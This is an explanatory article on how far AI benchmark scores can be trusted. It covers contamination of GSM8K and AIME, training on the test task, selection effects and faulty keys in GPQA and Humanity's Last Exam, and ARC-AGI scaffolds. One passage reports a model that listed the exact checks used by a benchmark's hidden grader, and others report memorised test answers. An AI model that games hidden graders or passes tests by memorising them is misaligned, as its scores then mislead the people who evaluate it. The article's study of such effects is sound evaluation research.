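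ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions with their answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 0.8%. The researchers counted a question only if the whole question and its answer matched, so the higher figure is unlikely to be a coincidence. A low figure doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions, because a model can be trained on a question without reproducing it.

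They then recalculated each score, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. Only 19.9% of the GSM8K questions could still count as correct, so ERNIE must have answered about 86% of those correctly, and the 17.2% is therefore not an estimate of how well it does arithmetic. The 86% may be too high, since some of the remaining questions may also have been in the training data. The true figure could be anywhere in a wide range, and new problems like those in GSM1k would measure it much better.

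Assistants show related signs after the later stages of training. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi-K3.1-Pro a coding-benchmark task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When they asked it to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, although the task never mentions them. They also ran two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Unlike the GSM1k team, they don't report using human programmers to check that the altered tasks are equally hard, so some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

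### Practising for the test without seeing it

A developer can train a model on thousands of problems similar to the test questions, or try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that scores best on the benchmark, without training on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They treat it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, whereas training on the test questions is malpractice.

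GSM1k can't detect this sort of preparation, because a model that has practised on half a million word problems is likely to do better even on ones it has never seen. To find out whether newer models learn better in general or have just practised more, we need to give the older models the same practice.

The researchers did this with 56 base models. They first compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began describing such practices in their reports. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

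They then fine-tuned every model, which means they trained it a little further on a smaller set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal, some from the level of guessing, and the newer ones much less. Afterwards the newer models' lead was half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

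The extra training did not erase all the real differences between the models, because those trained with more computation still scored higher, and the relationship between computation and scores was tighter than before. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, which is close to the lead that the newer models had held.

A third experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC tests school science and HellaSwag tests common sense. Both are usually scored by checking which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no real lead on either. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D and asked the model to choose one, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Switching MMLU from lettered options to the likelihood method removed nearly all of their lead there. Memorised questions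 would not explain this pattern well. The newer models seem mainly to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and may have had no more knowledge than the older ones.

By one measure, adjusting for practice made the progress since November 2023 for a given amount of computation about six times smaller. Developers were also using more computation, and the gains from that remained after the adjustment. The models in the study had at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are now well out of date, so the factor of six shouldn't be applied to current systems.

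The researchers compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Those runners really were faster there, but the races were a poor guide to who would win at sea level. The organisers allowed altitude training, and the researchers would likewise allow models to practise, but they suggest giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

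Developers have since made this preparation more systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by how similar they are to benchmark questions and keeps the closest ones for the main stage of training. Giving models equal practice has also become easier. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and no separate set of practice questions. GSM8K and a similar test called MathQA ranked models quite differently before this adjustment, but their rankings agreed much better afterwards.

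### This year's exam

Writing a replica like GSM1k is a lot of work, but schools and competitions write new exams every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. It also compares models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school contest, using human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. For example, if contestants at the same percentile scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024.

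Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this predicts, and one early reasoning model, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. The old AIME scores were therefore inflated, probably because AIME problems are all over the web. Yet the best models still averaged about 91% on four contests from 2025, and they beat the top 1% of human contestants on the two that had human results.

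Earlier exposure to the problems may have affected that 91% too. GPT-5, which had the highest average, came out in August 2025, after all four contests. The team also searched the web for the 2025 problems and found that 8 of the 30 on AIME had already appeared in a similar form, compared with 1 of 30 on HMMT. Most of these were easy problems.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for signs that models released after AIME 2025 had benefited from its publication. They used an older test, MATH-500, to predict each model's AIME score:

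logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the contest, otherwise 0)

logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), the same conversion from score to ability as in the S-curve. If leaked AIME problems had helped the later models, they would do better on AIME than other models with the same MATH-500 score, and γ would be positive. Among 90 models, γ was positive, but this could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude there is no clear sign of inflation, though they can't rule out a modest amount. The test could also miss inflation if the later models had seen more of the MATH-500 questions too, since both scores would then be inflated. This is possible because MATH-500 is older than all the models.

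Some researchers try to avoid contamination by using test questions published after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its main training data ends, but later stages of training can include newer material. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a system that got full marks on the theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The exam took place in July 2025, and the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a cutoff of January 2025. But Google released the model in February 2026, so its later training could have included the exam. The paper therefore treats contamination as a real possibility.

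An exam held after the model's release is a safer test. *Seirênes* (2026) reports a new training method that raised the AIME 2026 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model released in September 2024, from 5.3% to 17.8%. The model's original training can't have included those problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) used questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, prepared within two hours of their publication, before any developer could realistically have trained on them.

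Other recent checks point to some inflation, but less than the most sceptical accounts would predict:

- *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses India's entrance exam for its leading engineering colleges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 paper than on those from 2019 to 2024. With 190 questions in the new set, luck alone could move a score that much.
- *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six leading models by 7 points on average. The drop was almost 20 points in law and ethics, where a small change of wording can also change what the question means.
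- In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model on a low-effort setting answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about ten tokens (word fragments) each, too few for any working. On the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. It had probably memorised the first two answers, but this is only two problems.

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing how much of each test appears in their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that developers publish no such figures for most models. Outsiders can't calculate them without access to the data.

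### From new questions to different work

The replicas of ImageNet and GSM8K are good evidence that most of the progress on those tests carried over to new questions of the same kind, but they can't measure how far it carried beyond that. A fresh set of MMLU questions, for example, would probably have left the newer models' lead intact, because skill at multiple-choice questions also helps with new ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues detected the effect of this skill by giving every model the same practice, then confirmed it by changing the question format.

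In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91% on mathematics contests that ask for a final answer. Balunovic and colleagues also had experts grade its written proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and it earned 38% of the marks, even though it could write 32 attempts at each problem and choose the best. The Olympiad problems are harder too, so having to write proofs doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, fresh final-answer questions would not have measured how well the model writes proofs.

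Progress on a test can also carry over to other tasks. Recht and colleagues cite work by Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet models on images from other tasks. The models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the new tasks too, but only after this retraining.

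## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because they were hard

When language models began to do well on school problems, benchmark builders turned to people with doctorates for harder questions. Two of the resulting exams, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, became regular entries in the score tables that developers publish with new models. Both exams' builders chose questions for their difficulty, which they judged by testing people for GPQA and AI models for Humanity's Last Exam. This difference affects how we should read the early scores.

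### An exam that outsiders fail

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Steel.dev's catalogue of benchmarks.

A specialist wrote each GPQA question. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and another specialist tried the new version. Then three highly trained people from other fields attempted it, typically for more than half an hour and with free use of web search. "Google-proof" means that these outsiders still tended to get it wrong. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy gaps is wide enough to tell them apart. The answer takes one line of arithmetic using the uncertainty principle, but a biologist searching the web would first have to discover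 that the principle is relevant.

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. As Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains, these are questions that the specialists answered correctly and that at most one of the three outsiders did. (Vals AI is a company that tests models.)

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, gives human scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders, but those figures come from the wider pool of questions. On Diamond the specialists scored 81.3%, according to LabIndex, another benchmark catalogue. Part of the gap between the two groups on Diamond comes from the selection rule. Favouring questions that specialists got right raises the specialists' score, and if at most one in three outsiders may be right on each question, outsiders can't score above 33%.

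In 2023, the best set-up that Rein and colleagues tried with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored about 39%. Guessing earns 25%, so this is roughly what a candidate would get by knowing 19% of the answers and guessing the rest. Vals AI later ran the test on many newer models:

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
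| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated.

Scores may have no room left to improve. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would be 16 of the 198. A model that answered the other 182 correctly and guessed on those 16 would get about 186 right, or 94%. The best models get about 189 to 191. They might get the few extra marks by choosing the most likely answer to unclear questions, or by memorisation.

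It is harder to say how much of the rise came from preparation. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond figures with independent runs and found mostly small gaps, so exaggerated reporting isn't the explanation. But a model that had memorised the questions would do well on both, and the questions have been online since 2023. Private questions are better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on 40 difficult questions from CritPt v2, a private set of research-level physics problems. The model could run Python code to help with the calculations, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPQA, but a model that had only memorised old exam questions would not do this well.

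GPQA lasted about two years, which is long for a text-only exam with short answers. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, credits the expensive checking by experts. He points out that when o1 arrived, it saturated some mathematics tests that people had thought were hard, but raised scores on GPQA without saturating it.

### An exam that models fail

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, set out to build a harder exam. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Scale AI counted nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, most of them active researchers or professors.

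*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors first tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. If the question called for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these conditions. Human reviewers cut these to about 3,000 for the first release in January 2025, and the builders later settled on 2,500.

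GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the models came fairly close. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. That is a rise of about 32 points in roughly a year, though the two scores cover slightly different questions because Zhai and colleagues left out those with pictures. The best score was already about five times o1's when *Nature* published the exam on 29 January 2026, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

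### What the filter does to the scores

The entry test for Humanity's Last Exam used adversarial filtering, and luck affected which questions passed. Language models answer with some randomness, so the test let in some questions that the models missed once but could get right on another attempt.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions. Current models can't answer 600 of them, and answer each of the other 400 correctly 30% of the time. Four models each try every question once, and the builders keep the questions that all four get wrong.

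All 600 impossible questions stay in the exam. A solvable question stays only if all four models miss it, and the chance of that is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. About 96 of the 400 solvable questions therefore stay, and the finished exam has about 696 questions.

| Run | Expected correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions, before filtering | 120 | 12% |
| The filter run, on the 696 survivors | 0 | 0% |
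| The same models again, on the 696 survivors | 29 | 4% |

The models score zero at first because the builders kept only questions the models had got wrong. When the builders run the same models again, each gets about 30% of the 96 solvable questions right, and the score rises to 4% although no model has improved. Similarly, the ordinary coins in Engstrom and colleagues' example did not continue their lucky streaks.

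Phan and colleagues filtered the questions in Humanity's Last Exam against models that still scored above zero on it. They attribute those scores to this kind of randomness, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

But this effect, worth 4 points in the example and at most 8 for o1, is much smaller than the later rise of 32 points. That rise also doesn't include the gain from rerunning, because o1's 8.0% already came from a rerun.

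As in shash42's example, a model that wasn't used to filter the questions might get a larger unearned boost to its score. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, provides a rough check because it came out too late to be used in the filter. In Phan and colleagues' results, it scored 8.5% on the questions without pictures, hardly more than o1 scored on the whole exam.

So the filter mostly lowered the starting scores. In the example, the models' real score falls from 12% to 4% because the builders removed most of the questions the models could answer. A chart that begins with the finished exam makes those models look weaker than they were on the original pool of questions. But raising the score from 8% to 40% still required models that could answer many questions the earlier ones couldn't.

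Testers also use less strict filters. Artificial Analysis started with 70 CritPt questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. If GPT-6 Astra would also have solved those 30, its 72% on the remaining questions would correspond to 84% on the full set.

### Wrong answers in the key

Adversarial filtering also lets in mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so even an easy question can pass as one that models can't do. Suppose that only 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that the models "failed" all of those. That makes 2,800 bad questions among the 13,000 that reached the reviewers, or more than a fifth. (The real share is unknown, and contributors may have tried some questions several times.)

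The reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

The headline refers to an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of these agents and human experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that a question was accepted only if AI models failed to answer it correctly.

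Phan and colleagues, who built the exam, then ran their own check and got lower figures. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the exam, and with 18% or 25% of those in biology, chemistry and health, depending on how the team counted disagreement among reviewers. The 25% figure is not far from FutureHouse's.

One of Zhai and colleagues' corrections shows how an answer can be disputed. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a fast "draft" model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. Test-takers must say how often the main model accepts the proposals if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware computes the two steps slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the theory implies. An engineer who had measured the rate on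 real hardware might still prefer the original answer.

A team checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and certified only 668 without changes. They revised and certified another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Counting the last two groups, almost three-quarters of the exam, as wrong would seriously overstate the number of errors. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, which doesn't affect scoring. The uncertain group includes questions from subjects such as the humanities, where the team did not attempt repairs because the answers are hard to check.

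We can estimate the share of changed questions from the models' scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, but only 9.95 on the whole exam. If the gain came entirely from the changed questions, they made up 9.95/38.0 of the exam, or about 26%. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. Estimates of the share of faulty questions therefore range from about 15% to 30%, though they are based on different subjects and definitions of a fault.

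Correcting the questions raised the models' scores by roughly 8 to 11 points. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, went from 40.4% to 48.2%. Some of this gain may come from how the team looked for errors. They compared each answer key with answers from leading models, which makes a wrong key easier to notice when the models are right than when they are also wrong.

The faulty keys lowered scores and did not cause the rise. But we can't treat the difference between Gemini's corrected 48.2% and o1's uncorrected 8.0% as progress, because corrections would also have raised o1's score. That increase may have been large, since the filter had kept questions that o1 answered correctly but whose keys were wrong. Corrections alone raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the changed questions from 7.9% to 47.5%.

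### The shorter exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 it replaced the original in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of scores on nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. These scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, such as o1's 8.0%, because the builders selected the questions again. HLE-Diamond still separates the leading models, which GPQA no longer does.

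Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the format. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The model writes an answer rather than choosing from options, and a language model checks it against the answer key. The questions are public, so contamination is possible.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions. The models take this test without tools, so they have to recall obscure facts that a working scientist would look up. Much of what they still get wrong is therefore weak evidence of how useful they would be in a laboratory with a search engine.

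### What a high score predicted

People often describe GPQA as a test of "PhD-level science", which may lead readers to conclude that a model with a high score can do a scientist's job. Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer who develops benchmarks, discussed this on Epoch AI's podcast.

Burnham thinks a high GPQA score supports the narrower claim that the model can answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, including ones that need an expert. He thinks we can rely on this unless the developer trained the model on the test itself. GPQA doesn't test how much a model helps a working chemist, or a biologist with a chemistry problem, so we can't judge that from the score.

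Adamczewski finds it hard to say which tasks count as similar enough. In 2020, he would have expected an AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to have far larger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models were scoring around 50%. He partly blames his own naivety, but he also sees a pattern in which people design a test to capture something broad, models do very well on it, and their usefulness in the real world lags behind. Long, complicated work may be very hard to turn into a test.

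Burnham agrees that people expect too much of benchmarks, but he doesn't think the effects were small, since investors put enormous sums into AI and consumers now pay for it. He compares GPQA with Winograd schemas, an older test in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. People once listed a good score on this test as one of the signs of general AI. The world didn't change immediately when models scored well, but Burnham thinks their scores were a real sign that computers could now handle ordinary language. Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there.

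Adamczewski's disappointment dates from when models scored about 50% on GPQA, a score GPT-4o reached in May 2024. A model with that score can answer only a third of the questions without guessing. The modest effects of AI in 2024 are therefore weak evidence about what a model that scores 95% can do. By the time models reached 95%, they could also write software and work with tools for hours, so it is hard to say how much of their effect came from the skill that GPQA measures.

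When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, they wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. To prevent overreading, Burnham suggests building benchmarks from tasks that people already care about, so that nobody has to extrapolate very far from the score. Adamczewski also wants more realistic tests, but expects them to still leave out some of what makes real work difficult.

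## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to resist preparation

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to be a test that nobody could study for. Its puzzles consist of coloured squares, and most people can solve them with a little thought, whereas GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam require knowledge that few people have. AI systems mostly failed the puzzles for five years.

### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) set out his reasons in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and probably at learning other things too. Strong play by a program is not evidence of an ability to learn, because its developers can write strategy into it or let it play millions of practice games. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can reach almost any level at one task with a system that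 can do nothing else.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formal definition roughly divides the skill a system reaches by the built-in knowledge and practice it needed to get there. Skill counts for more on tasks unlike those the system has met before. If two people score 80% in a Finnish exam, one after a year of lessons and the other after ten, they are equally skilled, but the first is the more efficient learner.

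With this definition, Chollet can also answer the complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts whenever a machine passes a test. In his view, chess was never a good goal for research on general intelligence, and this became obvious once a narrow program mastered it.

### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet released his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in the same year. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. The test-taker sees a few demonstrations, usually about three, each with an input grid and the output grid it turns into. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, in ten colours. Without being told the rule, the test-taker then has two attempts to produce the output for a new input, and every square must be right.

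Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss an easy puzzle with three rows and three columns. Each input row contains one grey square. Suppose a demonstration looks like this:

| Row | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top | black, black, grey | green, green, green |
| Middle | black, grey, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Bottom | grey, black, black | red, red, red |

Each output row has a single colour, which might depend on the row's height in the grid or on the position of the grey square in the corresponding input row. If another demonstration has grey on the right in all three input rows and an output that is entirely green, the colour can't depend on height. So grey on the right gives a green row, grey in the middle a yellow one and grey on the left a red one. For a new input whose rows have grey on the right, left and middle, in that order, the output rows are green, red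 and yellow.

A random guess will almost certainly be wrong, because nine squares can be coloured with ten colours in a billion ways. Each puzzle has its own rule, but the puzzles require only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects, simple shapes and counting.

The demonstrations fit more than one rule. One program that generates extra examples of this puzzle divides wider rows into three regions and colours each row by the region that holds the odd square. This rule also fits the demonstrations, but Beger and colleagues point out that a solver would have little reason to think of it. Solvers therefore have to find the rule the human author had in mind.

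### Who has seen the questions

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a yearly competition and maintains three kinds of test set:

- Anyone can download the public set and train a model on it.
- The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. It has to send the questions to the companies' servers, so they could leak.
- Only the competition uses the fully private set. Entries run offline on limited hardware, so nothing can leak.

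The big commercial models therefore have no scores on the fully private set. (The competition also has a "public leaderboard", which despite its name shows scores on hidden questions.)

Scores also depend on whether a model works alone or in a scaffold built for these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists plain language models, reasoning systems and competition entries separately, and plots each score against its cost. The competition limits that cost to about $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each.

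### Five slow years, then one fast one

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%. Language models grew enormously over the next four years, but this hardly helped on ARC-AGI-1, and the best private score in 2024 was 53.5%. Then, in December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years, which is long for a benchmark, although expert-made tests did tend to last longer than others in the survey of 60 benchmarks.

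The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but many puzzles combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that the most capable AI systems of 2025 at first scored only in the low single digits.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
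|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% | |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | |
| Dec 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | about $20 (first estimate) |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro alone | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
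| Dec 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | at most about $0.42 |

By early 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% and GPT-5.4 Pro 83.3%, according to IntuitionLabs, and two systems with elaborate scaffolds had reportedly scored more than 95%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the December result won the competition's Grand Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) adds that four teams passed 85%. Those teams answered questions nobody outside the foundation could have seen, at about a fiftieth of o3's cost per puzzle on the easier test.

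### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation switched from static puzzles to small games. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

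level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Extra credit for beating the baseline is capped. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could get that score by finishing only the first level of four of the 55 games in as many actions as the human baseline, or only the first level of all 55 in 3.7 times as many. The models did very badly, but even a model that finished every level of every game would score only 11% if it took three times as many actions as the human baseline.

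The human score of 100% also needs careful interpretation, because the baseline for each level comes from people who completed it. Someone who gave up after three of the five levels would score at most 40%.

| Date | Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
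| Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns stem from a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved an open problem in mathematics did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The score tripled when OpenAI kept that reasoning and let the model condense a long history to make room.

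ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both arrangements. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. The standard results are better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter results seem a fairer measure of what the models can do, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago and the adapter gives no advice about the games.

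Scaffolds designed around the games can raise scores sharply. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Their scaffold scored about 99% on the public games, but the foundation has released one that gets 100% on those games by replaying human solutions. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another.

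### What raised the scores

The winning 2025 entry, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, which comes closest to preparing for the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a new one of the same kind will probably resemble one the model has practised. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. A private test set doesn't prevent it, because it doesn't require any test questions to leak.

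The foundation believes something like this has happened with commercial models, by accident or on purpose. It noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving puzzles, called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour codes, but the prompt contained only the numbers. Gemini's training data clearly included ARC material, but the public puzzles exist partly for training, so this doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of synthetic ones. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much such exposure helped.

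The top-scoring competition entries in 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which adjusts a network to a puzzle's demonstrations just before it answers. CompressARC, an extreme version, has only 76,000 parameters and starts from random values for every puzzle, with no other data, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone, and the network also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

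These small networks learn a lot from very little data, which is what Chollet wanted to reward, but they can only solve these puzzles. They are good evidence for an objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The idea of adjusting a model to a new task applies more widely, but a high score from such a network is little evidence of ability at other tasks.

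Program search is the oldest method. The 2020 winner tried combinations of operations that people had written for grid puzzles, so people supplied much of the intelligence. The approach can be very cheap. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any neural network, for $0.000035 per puzzle. In newer systems, a language model writes the candidate programs. Writing and testing code is useful almost everywhere, unlike a hand-made library of grid operations, which is preparation for the test.

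Long reasoning is the best candidate for a general method. OpenAI didn't invent it for ARC puzzles, and the same kind of model made large gains in mathematics and programming. But o3 isn't clean evidence of generality, because its training data included public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, as Beger and colleagues mention. Longer reasoning can also be wasteful. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, while the Deep Think version used 138,000.

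In Poetiq's scaffold, a system proposes a rule, checks it and tries to repair it. Repeating this process raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost. Refinement works well here because every puzzle includes demonstrations, and a rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. The method applies wherever answers are easy to check, which includes programming with good unit tests but not choosing a business strategy.

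The best recent systems combine these methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open language model and an ordinary coding agent. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and another revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system's best entries scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboards, and Frieder credits the combination rather than any one part. The team did not train the system on the test games, but used reinforcement learning for one selected entry in each competition.

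### Solving a puzzle and knowing its rule

A person who has worked out the grey-square rule could also spot a wrong example or make up a new one. Beger and colleagues tested five models on skills like these, using the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Each model had to write a program for a puzzle's rule, judge five examples, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

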